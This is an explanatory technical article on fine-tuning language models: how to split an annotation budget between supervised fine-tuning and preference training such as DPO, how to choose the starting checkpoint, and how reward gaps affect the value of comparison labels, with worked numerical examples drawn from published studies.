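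However, skipping SFT altogether worked poorly. Models with 1 or 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all when DPO started from the base model. With enough comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model got better at summarising and following instructions, but its mathematics improved only modestly. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget raised performance on GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

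They fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and compared using 1,000, 100 or no demonstrations. Even a small number of demonstrations made a large difference in mathematics, while the benefit grew gradually in instruction following. This is plausibly because a base model already writes ordinary prose, which is most of what an instruction-following answer needs, but seldom lays out a numbered solution.

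### Why mathematics stalls without demonstrations

To see what was going wrong, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen responses to GSM8K problems from each model. They noted whether each response had the right final answer, used any multistep reasoning, and followed the requested layout exactly. They did not check whether individual steps were correct.

The base model often replied with just a number or a phrase, even though its instructions asked for numbered steps. DPO on 10,000 comparisons produced more multistep answers, but the model did not reliably learn the layout and its accuracy barely improved. Its answers also rambled, averaging 568 characters, compared with 289 for the base model and 457 for the training answers. On the boots problem, it stated five times that the total was "38 + 0" and never reached an answer. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons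 averaged 446 characters per answer, and its layout and accuracy were much better.

The DPO loss helps explain this, because it measures only the change in the odds between the chosen and rejected answers, not how probable either of them is. Take a base model that gives a bare, wrong number 98% of the time, a correct worked solution 1% of the time and a faulty worked solution 1% of the time. If every comparison is between a correct and a faulty worked solution, and β is 0.1, two very different policies have the same loss:

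| | Bare number | Correct solution | Faulty solution | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 98% | 1.99% | 0.01% | 0.46 |
| Policy B | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.46 |

Both policies write the correct solution about 200 times as often as the faulty one, but policy B solves nearly every problem and policy A solves 2% of them. Bare numbers never appear in the comparisons, so the loss does not directly train either policy to write them less often.

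The SFT loss, by contrast, is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answer itself. For the correct solution, it is 3.9 under policy A and 0.01 under policy B, so SFT strongly favours B. Suppose a short round of SFT reduces bare numbers to 2% of answers and leaves correct and faulty solutions at 49% each. DPO can then reach the same 200-to-1 ratio of correct to faulty solutions by shifting probability from the faulty ones to the correct ones, which makes about 97.5% of answers correct. The fine-tuned model is a better reference because most of its answers are already the kind that the comparisons cover.

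Lowering the DPO loss can even lead a model to favour bad answers that the reference model never writes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers: one chosen, one rejected, and a third that the reference model never writes. A policy can minimise the DPO loss by giving the chosen answer a probability of 10%, the rejected answer 0%, and that third answer 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules this out. The rambling solutions from DPO without SFT may be a milder case of the same problem.

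Raghavendra and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the penalty for departing from the base model's style. When they lowered β, which weakens that penalty, DPO from the base model did slightly better at mathematics with both 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. The small gain suggests that the penalty is only part of the problem; lowering β doesn't add any bare numbers to the comparisons.

The way Raghavendra and colleagues made the mathematics comparisons probably exaggerated the contrast. A Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had been through SFT on 1,000 solutions wrote all the answers, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and layout. Both answers in most pairs therefore probably had roughly the right layout, much as in the table. The run with a 10% SFT share also started from a model with the same amount of SFT as the one that wrote its comparisons, which suits DPO well, while the run without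 SFT had to learn from answers unlike its own. Comparisons that included the base model's bare numbers as rejected answers might have taught the run without SFT more about layout, but they did not test this.

### An earlier ablation on a chat model

Developers had seen a similar failure in chat. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, built a chat model from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They used about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 for SFT, and comparisons on 64,000 prompts for DPO. Four different models had answered each of those prompts, and GPT-4 had rated the answers. To find out which steps mattered, they trained four versions, with one pass through each dataset:

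| Training | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

GPT-4 judges the answers in both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench scores answers in short conversations, and AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

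In Tunstall and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with DPO but no SFT scored low at least partly because it failed to end its answers. When asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place, it correctly said second, but then printed the markers that separate turns in a conversation over and over. A fairly small number of demonstrations could probably have fixed this. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that the model could not learn from feedback without SFT, but their sample answers suggest a narrower problem.

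The result also depends on the method. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) trained Mistral 7B on the same kind of comparisons without SFT. DPO again did worse than SFT alone, but KTO and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) roughly matched it. CPO's result is less surprising because its loss includes a term for imitating the chosen answer, so it does some SFT itself. Some stronger base models have since managed without a separate SFT stage.

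### When better demonstrations replace feedback

In the Zephyr ablation, DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points and left the AlpacaEval win rate almost unchanged. The MT-Bench improvement has two possible explanations. Comparisons may teach something that demonstrations can't, or they may have passed on some of GPT-4's knowledge of what a good answer looks like, since GPT-4 judged the answers being compared and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations.

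In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation. They trained several base models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One group had SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO on comparisons from the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Another group had only SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They chose 10% because, in a test on Llama 7B, performance rose quickly with the first demonstrations and hardly at all after that.

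DPO with GPT-4's feedback usually beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well as DPO or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the judgements, DPO added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4. The setup should have favoured DPO, because the same model judged answers in both training and evaluation.

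Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 answers ranked by quality. A strong teacher mostly gave answers around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than training the student on perfectly labelled comparisons of its own answers, because those comparisons contained almost no answers as good as the teacher's. Demonstrations avoid this coverage problem by adding good answers from another source.

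The benefit of feedback also varied between base models. Llama 7B gained little from it, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether its answers simply made poor comparisons. They trained Llama on comparisons made with Mistral 7B's answers, and the other way round:

| Model trained with DPO | Comparisons from Llama 7B | Comparisons from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

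Changing the comparisons moved the AlpacaEval win rates by less than three points, while changing the base model moved them by more than 20. In the main experiments, one answer in each pair came from the SFT teacher, so changing the comparisons may have replaced only the other answer. Even so, the difference suggests that a weak base model can limit the result in ways that better comparisons don't fix.

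These findings concern feedback from AI, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending them to people. A person may recognise a detailed, well-informed answer without having the time or knowledge to write one. Human demonstrations can therefore be worse than the answers those people would prefer, and comparisons can make up the difference. A language model that judges well can usually write well too, and writing one answer may take less compute than reading two long ones.

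The mathematics results from Raghavendra and colleagues fit this account. GPT-4o both wrote their demonstrations and judged their comparisons, and they report that even the best split did only modestly better than SFT alone.

### How exact the split needs to be

Many ways of splitting the annotation budget between SFT and RL score close to the best one. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the four-task experiment with newer models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Results were similar, though noisier, when they replaced DPO with GRPO.

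A wide range of splits can work well even if 5,000 well-divided examples can match 20,000 badly divided ones. Scores rise slowly once a model has several thousand examples, so a split that lowers the score by only a few percent can cancel out the benefit of thousands of examples. A wide range of good splits can also mean that training helped little, however the examples were divided. On helpfulness, for example, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 after.

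An even split is not always safe either. For Llama models on helpfulness, it came within 5% of the best score in only 20% of the cases that Wang and colleagues checked. They recommend a search on the smallest model in the same family:

1. Train the small model with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, using the full planned budget each time.
2. Keep the shares that score within 5 to 10% of the best.
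3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

At a tolerance of 5%, this gave a good split for the larger model in 94% of cases. Five runs on a 1-billion-parameter model took about as long as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model, roughly 100 minutes on one GPU.

The search saves computing time but not annotation. With a budget of 10,000 examples, it needs 10,000 comparisons for the run without SFT and 10,000 demonstrations for the run with only SFT, which together are twice the budget. The search therefore suits developers who already have plenty of data or can generate it cheaply.

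A modest share of SFT also worked well when rewards were based on task success instead of preferences. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained models on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. For a fixed budget, brief SFT followed by a larger share of reinforcement learning gave the best balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Repeating the same demonstrations many times improved results on familiar problems but eventually hurt them on unfamiliar ones. Long SFT can also make a model's answers less varied.

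### Spending a budget of 10,000 examples

A reasonable plan for a single well-defined task is 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons, if the base model has 7 or 8 billion parameters and demonstrations cost about as much as comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this split among others, and it includes more than the 1,000 demonstrations that fixed the cold-start problem in mathematics.

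How much SFT to do first also depends on the price of data. GPT-4o cost Raghavendra and colleagues about $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, so the whole dataset would cost about $14. For human work they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, which brings the total to between $6,300 and $7,500. A long answer from an expert would cost far more than a dollar. When they simulated different prices, spending more on SFT after an initial amount was worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

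If the money would buy 10,000 comparisons and nothing else, these splits seem sensible:

| Price of a demonstration, in comparisons | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Share of money spent on SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 30% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 6,000 | 40% |

Of the splits in the table, Raghavendra and colleagues directly tested only the first. The other rows keep about 1,000 demonstrations where the budget allows, because the model needs a certain number of examples to learn the format, regardless of their share of the budget. In the last row, 1,000 demonstrations would use up the entire budget, so 400 is a compromise based on the finding that even 100 helped in mathematics. The exact numbers probably matter less as demonstrations become more expensive, since Wang and colleagues found that the range of good splits generally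 widened.

It makes sense to buy the demonstrations in stages. After the first 1,000, the developer can fine-tune the model and repeat the coverage test. If nearly all the answers follow the format and stop properly, and the best of several answers is good, the developer can spend the money on comparisons. If many still fail, the developer should buy another 500 or 1,000 demonstrations first.

A developer who wants more evidence can run a smaller search. With 2,500 demonstrations and 4,500 comparisons, they can try SFT shares of 10, 25 and 50% at a budget of 5,000 examples, drawing different amounts from the same data each time. They can then use the results to decide which examples to buy for the remaining 3,000.

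The plan would be wrong for a budget spread over many unrelated tasks. With ten tasks and 1,000 examples for each, every task would have about the amount of data at which SFT alone did best. Tasks that share a format can share some demonstrations, so the right SFT share for a general assistant is probably between 25% and 100%. These experiments don't establish the exact share because they trained on one task at a time.

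If a much stronger model is available and the developer has permission to train on its answers, the results from Sharma and colleagues support using that model to write demonstrations for most or all of the prompts, then checking on a small set whether comparisons improve the results further. A starting model that already follows the format and reliably ends its answers may need few or no new demonstrations.

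These findings are less certain for larger models and other training methods. Both budget studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and both tested models on the same kind of task used in training. Neither tested PPO with a reward model trained on the purchased comparisons. A developer using that method may need more comparisons than the plan allows, because the reward model must score new answers throughout training.

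## Choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint to continue from

An SFT run normally saves the model at regular intervals, and the developer chooses one of these checkpoints for preference training. This checkpoint usually serves as both the starting policy and the reference model. Developers often take the one with the best test score or the lowest validation loss, which is the SFT loss on demonstrations held back from training. Either can be a poor choice, because preference training works by selecting among a model's answers, and a model can score well while giving much the same answer every time.

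### Average quality and spread

Suppose checkpoint A writes better answers on average than checkpoint B, but B's answers vary more. Assume that for both checkpoints the quality of answers to a prompt is normally distributed, that one point of quality equals one unit of reward, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 6.0 | 5.5 |
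| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers with quality above 8 | 0.003% | 4.8% |
| Average best of 2 answers | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average best of 16 answers | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Chance that a judge picks the better of 2 answers | 63% | 79% |
| Average quality after ideal training, β = 1 | 6.25 | 7.75 |

A is the better choice if no further training is planned. B is the better start for preference training because its answers vary more, which gives training more to select from. Its comparisons also have clearer labels, since the two answers in a pair usually differ more. The last row follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which raises the mean of a normally distributed reward by its variance divided by β. That adds 0.25 points for A and 2.25 for B. A would stay ahead only if β were above 4, so the checkpoint with the higher average can still be the better start when the KL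 penalty is very strong.

Variety in wording alone would not help. If B's answers were phrased differently but equally good, a judge would have no reason to prefer one over another.

### How imitation narrows the answers

When SFT makes a demonstrated token more likely, every other token becomes less likely, including other good ones. Early in training this mostly helps, because the tokens that lose probability belong to bad answers. Later, more of the lost probability comes from good alternatives that the demonstrations don't use. Suppose two openings to an answer are equally good, and a model goes from choosing them equally often to choosing one of them 95% of the time. Its entropy over the two openings, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, falls from 0.69 to 0.20. *Light-IF* (2025), which trains models to follow complex instructions, reports that SFT also lowers entropy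 on prompts outside the training data, and that this harms later reinforcement learning.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, tested how a narrow reference model affects preference training. In a toy experiment, the true distribution had eight clusters of points. A broad model covered six of them, and a narrowed copy covered four. Samples from both models had an average log-probability of about −2.27 under the true distribution, so a test that looked only at typical samples would have missed the narrowed model's loss of coverage. Points from the true distribution revealed the loss, with an average log-probability of −2.96 under the narrowed model and −2.01 under the broad one.

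Cha and Cho then trained models towards a rare cluster with PPO, GRPO and DPO. Starting from the narrowed model consistently gave worse results than training the broad model and narrowing it afterwards. They found the same in small SmolLM2 language models. The narrowing in these experiments came from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. SFT on a stronger model's answers is similar, but these results are only indirect evidence about SFT checkpoints.

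### Choosing a checkpoint for preference training

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Select Before Use*, where they compared SFT checkpoints as starting and reference models for preference training. The choice of checkpoint substantially changed the final result, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was often a poor choice. They attribute this to a conflict between imitation, which SFT trains, and telling good answers from bad, which preference training needs.

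A checkpoint can have a lower loss on good answers and still be worse at ranking them above bad ones. In an invented example, one checkpoint gives a good answer a log-probability of −40 and a bad answer −38, while another gives them −42 and −50. The first has the lower loss on the good answer, but only the second assigns the good answer a higher probability than the bad one.

Li and colleagues propose a measure called RewardRank, which estimates how well a checkpoint already matches the preference objective. It requires no training, so a developer can apply it to every checkpoint before choosing one. Their largest reported gain was on the Zephyr recipe, where the checkpoint RewardRank selected raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for longer answers, by 67.6% relative to the baselines. A rise from 10% to 16.8%, for example, would be a relative gain of about that size.

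A similar but simpler check is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the checkpoint gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Long answers have lower total probabilities, so it is usually fairer to compare the average log-probability per token. If a chosen answer has 100 tokens averaging −0.5 and a rejected one has 40 tokens averaging −0.8, the totals are −50 and −32, so the rejected answer ranks higher by total but the chosen answer ranks higher by average.

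A fine-tuned checkpoint is unlikely to have high ranking accuracy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that reference models rarely rank the answers in common preference datasets accurately, even though many had probably trained on the chosen answers. The measure is more useful for comparing checkpoints than for deciding whether one is good enough.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on several preference datasets in turn and uses a related rule to choose checkpoints. It holds out a quarter of each dataset and selects the checkpoint that has raised the per-token likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in the largest share of the held-out comparisons. That checkpoint becomes the starting and reference model for the next dataset. A developer could apply the same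 rule to SFT checkpoints by measuring the change from the base model, though it was designed for stages of preference training.

Wrong rankings matter for DPO because they can be hard to reverse. Cha and Cho argue that comparisons with a very improbable chosen answer receive almost no gradient. That cannot be true at the first step, when every comparison has a weight of 0.5, but the weight can fall later. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected answer starts with a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, which can easily happen with long answers. By the time the policy makes the two equally probable, the weight has fallen to 0.007, so further progress is slow. In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how ambiguous comparisons can also dominate DPO's updates when the reference model agrees poorly with human preferences.

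### Predictors from experiments with verifiable rewards

Larger experiments on checkpoint choice have used verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to fine-tune models of up to 12 billion parameters in many ways, train them with GRPO and test them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Models fine-tuned for eight passes through the same demonstrations scored higher after SFT than those fine-tuned for two, but visibly lower after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but left less room for later improvement.

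They then asked which measurements, taken before reinforcement learning, best predicted the order of the models after it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders match exactly. Each row covers 10 to 17 fine-tuned models.

| What differed between the models | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
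| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The lower rows have no entries for held-out loss because there is no test set on which to fairly compare the loss of models trained on different kinds of demonstrations. Pass@1 was still a fairly good guide, but it was misleading when extra SFT raised the score and reduced the benefit of later training.

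Held-out loss works well here, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues included heavily overtrained models, whose held-out loss rose sharply. Loss can identify those models even when it is too imprecise to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. The two tasks also differ, since a chat prompt has many good answers that look nothing like the demonstration. Kang and colleagues also ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so their checkpoints never served as reference models.

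The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can be a poor choice even when no reinforcement learning follows SFT. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 such SFT runs, mostly in mathematics, and found that this checkpoint was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the run.

Stopping SFT too early is also risky. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model to run code while solving mathematics problems, then started reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after 1, 8 or 16 passes of SFT. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed. After one pass, the model often ran code without much purpose, and reinforcement learning amplified the habit. After 16 passes, the model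 had a higher pass@1 than after 8 but had begun to copy incidental features of its teacher's answers. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and answer length, because answers grow too long with either too little or too much SFT.

### When pass@k gives the wrong order

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that pass@k does not always preserve the ranking. They kept the demonstrations fixed, about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, and changed the SFT loss. Every model then went through the same GRPO training with verifiable rewards. These are some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

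| SFT loss | pass@1 before | pass@128 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 22.5% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| TopLogP, which skips tokens the model finds unlikely | 20.0% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| Power loss, which gives unlikely tokens less weight | 8.8% | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| PEAR, token-level | 20.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% |

TopLogP had nearly three times the pass@128 of plain SFT, but its final score was a third of plain SFT's. Across all nine versions with a pass@128 figure, the rank correlation with the final score is about −0.5 for pass@128 and about +0.5 for pass@1. Nine models are enough to show that a higher pass@128 can go with a lower final score, but too few to establish that it generally does.

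The most likely explanation for the conflict with Kang and colleagues is that the two groups varied different things. Kang and colleagues changed the amount and choice of data but used an ordinary SFT loss. A loss that skips difficult tokens may preserve much of the base model's variety without teaching it to solve puzzles reliably. That variety would raise pass@128 but do little to help training. A model that solves a puzzle once in 100 attempts has a pass@128 of 72%, but a group of 16 answers will include a correct one only 15% of the time. This cannot fully explain TopLogP, which started at 20% and got worse.

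The measurements also have problems. In the same results, plain SFT has a pass@8 of 27.5%, which is higher than its pass@128. That is impossible if both come from the same set of samples. Most scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of only 80 puzzles. The gap between final scores of 10% and 30% is too large for the small test alone to explain, but the ranking also depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B, TopLogP finished at 58.8% and plain SFT at 42.5%.

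Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor starts to demonstrations that continue in ways the model would not continue on its own. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it rarely revisits those passages. Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight in SFT if the model being trained is less likely to produce the rest of the demonstration than the model that wrote it. In mathematics, PEAR raised average pass@1 after GRPO by 4 to 6 percentage points on three models and by 25 points on a fourth. They have not tested it with a learned reward model.

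### Variety as a signal to stop

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) proposes stopping SFT when the variety of the model's answers peaks. In its mathematics experiments, which also used verifiable rewards, the best-scoring checkpoint often led to worse results after reinforcement learning than the most varied one. The best-scoring checkpoint had moved too far from the base model's distribution, which the paper calls distributional forgetting, and this happened even before the usual signs of overfitting appeared. The paper also introduces Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, which adjusts the loss on individual tokens and short sequences to limit this drift, and which produced still better results.

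The two proposed measures of variety are cheap to compute:

- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, averaged over the positions in sampled answers. Higher values mean more varied choices.
- **Self-BLEU** compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt and measures how many short word sequences they share. Lower values mean more varied answers.

Neither measure distinguishes good variety from bad. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added an entropy bonus to the SFT loss. A small bonus hardly changed entropy, a moderate one did not reliably improve results, and a large one pushed some predictions towards random choice. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked much better on knowledge tests, probably because the remaining tokens include names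 and numbers that should stay fixed.

A checkpoint can also stay too close to the base model. When Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT, a coefficient of 0.03 gave a final score of 42.8%, well above plain SFT. A coefficient of 1.0 gave only 8.8%, presumably because it left the model little room to learn from the demonstrations. Developers should therefore compare variety only among checkpoints that already write acceptable answers.

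### A selection procedure

For a run of three passes through a few thousand demonstrations, saving a checkpoint every half pass gives six candidates. The base model is worth including as a seventh. The developer also needs about 300 prompts for the coverage test, split into two equal sets, and, if possible, a few hundred held-out comparisons.

1. **Remove the clear failures.** These are checkpoints that often ignore the format or fail to stop, and those with both a lower average score and a higher held-out loss than another checkpoint trained on the same data.
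2. **Run the coverage test on the first half,** with 16 answers to each prompt, and record the spread within each prompt as well as the average and best scores. The best-of-16 score is a sensible main criterion because it rewards both quality and useful variety.
3. **Check entropy and self-BLEU.** A sharp loss of variety between two checkpoints with similar scores is a reason to prefer the earlier one.
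4. **Measure ranking accuracy on the held-out comparisons,** especially before DPO. With 500 comparisons, each estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences mean little.
5. **Repeat the judging on the second half of the prompts** for the best two or three checkpoints.

The last step guards against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of their test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half. If the leading candidates are that close, it hardly matters which one the developer picks.

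A short trial of preference training is the only reliable test when the measures rank the candidates differently, or when the candidates come from different SFT losses or data mixtures. A trial is also worthwhile before a large PPO run, since most of the evidence for the other measures comes from training with verifiable rewards. For each finalist, the developer can sample pairs of answers to the same 1,000 prompts, have an AI judge label them, and train with the method and β planned for the main run. Each finalist should serve as its own reference model, as it would in the main run.

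The trial needs to continue until scores begin to level off, because the model that improves fastest at first does not always finish best. With a dozen or more candidates, Kang and colleagues suggest running full training on a few and fitting a line to predict the final scores of the rest. When they fitted the line to five Llama models, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation in the final scores of the other eleven, compared with 57% for pass@1. For preference training, final scores should come from comparing every trained model with the same set of answers from an outside source. Ranking models by their gain over their own starting points would favour the checkpoints that started worst.

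## Collecting comparisons between the model's own answers

After choosing a checkpoint, the developer has annotators compare its answers. A weak model can spoil these comparisons in several ways, which need different remedies.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. A good answer recommends blotting the stain, then using cool water and a mild detergent. A weak model might write any of these pairs instead:

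- One answer recommends bleach, which damages wool, and the other recommends boiling water, which shrinks it. They are about equally bad, so annotators choose almost at random.
- Both answers recommend boiling water, but one has a friendlier tone. Annotators may agree that the friendlier one is better, but the label contains no evidence that boiling water is a mistake.
- One answer is about the stain, and the other just repeats the question. Every annotator prefers the first. A reward model can learn from this that answers should address the question, but not what makes one cleaning method better than another.

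### How many labels a close pair needs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the better of two answers 55% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.2. If p is the chance that one label is right, the number of independent labels needed for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time is roughly

n ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

| Reward gap | One label is right | Two annotators agree | Labels for a 95% reliable majority |
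|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | about 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | about 42 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | about 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 1 |

The formula gives values that are too low when there are few labels, so the last two rows come from exact counts. The third column matters because a collector can measure how often annotators agree, but not how often they are right.

Developers usually collect one or a few labels for each of many pairs and rely on the reward model to average out the mistakes. This is much harder when the two answers in a pair are close in quality. If 10,000 pairs with a gap of 0.2 were each labeled once, about 4,500 of the labels would be wrong, compared with about 2,700 for a gap of 1.

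### When an even contest is informative

These figures suggest that collectors should look for wide gaps, but a standard result in statistics seems to recommend the opposite. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or clarity. The Fisher information of a comparison measures how precisely its label helps to estimate the weights. For a single feature φ, it is

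information = p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)²

The first factor is largest, at 0.25, when annotators are evenly split, and falls to 0.05 when 95% of them prefer the same answer. Shen and colleagues compare lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

The second factor resolves the contradiction. If the answers differ in only one feature, and its weight is 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap:

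| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most informative gap here is about 2.4. Below that, the answers are too alike, and above it, the result is too predictable.

A comparison that splits annotators evenly can be very informative when the answers differ on more than one feature. Suppose one answer is accurate but hard to follow, and the other contains an error but is clear, so that the first scores 2 points higher on accuracy and 2 points lower on clarity. If annotators value accuracy and clarity equally, they will split evenly, and each label will provide 1 unit of information about how they weigh the two. Two paraphrases that differ by only 0.1 on each feature would also split annotators evenly, but each label would provide 0.0025 units, 400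 times less. Anyone collecting comparisons who sees an even split should therefore check whether the answers differ in substance.

The same formula applies to the jumper examples. When both answers recommend boiling water, the difference on that feature is zero, so no number of labels will reveal the fault. Labels comparing bleach with boiling water show only which of the two bad methods annotators dislike more.

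Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure called connectivity. It is low if any two candidate reward functions differ on the answers a developer cares about but hardly differ on the training comparisons, because the developer then can't tell from the labels which function is right. Comparisons decided entirely by broken grammar have this problem, since many reward functions penalise broken grammar but rank good answers differently.

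The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from UltraFeedback. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety, which had low connectivity to this test, were 74% and 75% accurate. A dataset of forum answers had much higher connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 78%, even though the dataset's reward gaps were smaller. Training on UltraFeedback's own comparisons gave 82%. Four datasets are not many, but this order makes sense if the subject of the comparisons matters as well as their clarity.

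In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that rejected answers lowered connectivity when they were either much worse than the chosen answers or nearly as good. Selecting rejected answers to raise connectivity improved accuracy when reward gaps were large, but not when they were tiny.

### Measured accuracy and agreement

The best-known figures by size of preference come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat models of that name. Annotators chose the better of two answers and recorded how much better it was. Meta then measured how often its reward models picked the same answer on held-out comparisons:

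| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These accuracies reflect both noisy labels and mistakes by the reward model. Even a perfect reward model would match only 55% of labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2, so accuracy on the bottom ratings may have little room to improve.

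In Meta's safety data, the reward model's accuracy depended more on whether the two answers differed in safety than on whether they were unsafe. The model matched the annotators' choices on 94.3% of pairs in which only the chosen answer was safe, compared with 59.9% of pairs in which both answers were unsafe and 56.9% of pairs in which both were safe. Pairs of unsafe answers made up 35% of the safety data.

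*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested whether the absolute quality of answers affects DPO, using 2,000 pairs of high-scoring answers and 2,000 pairs of low-scoring ones. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 2.7% and 2.9% for Llama 3 8B, and 4.2% and 3.3% for Mistral 7B. These small differences are limited evidence that DPO can work as well with a weak model's answers, because the two answers in every pair had identical scores, which left little to learn from either set. A fairer test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring pairs in which one answer was clearly better than the other.

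People still often disagree, even with their own earlier choices, about answers from much stronger models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to their own questions, with and without access to personal memories. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (34 of 46 pairs, or 74%) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29, or 59%), but the samples are too small to be sure of that difference.

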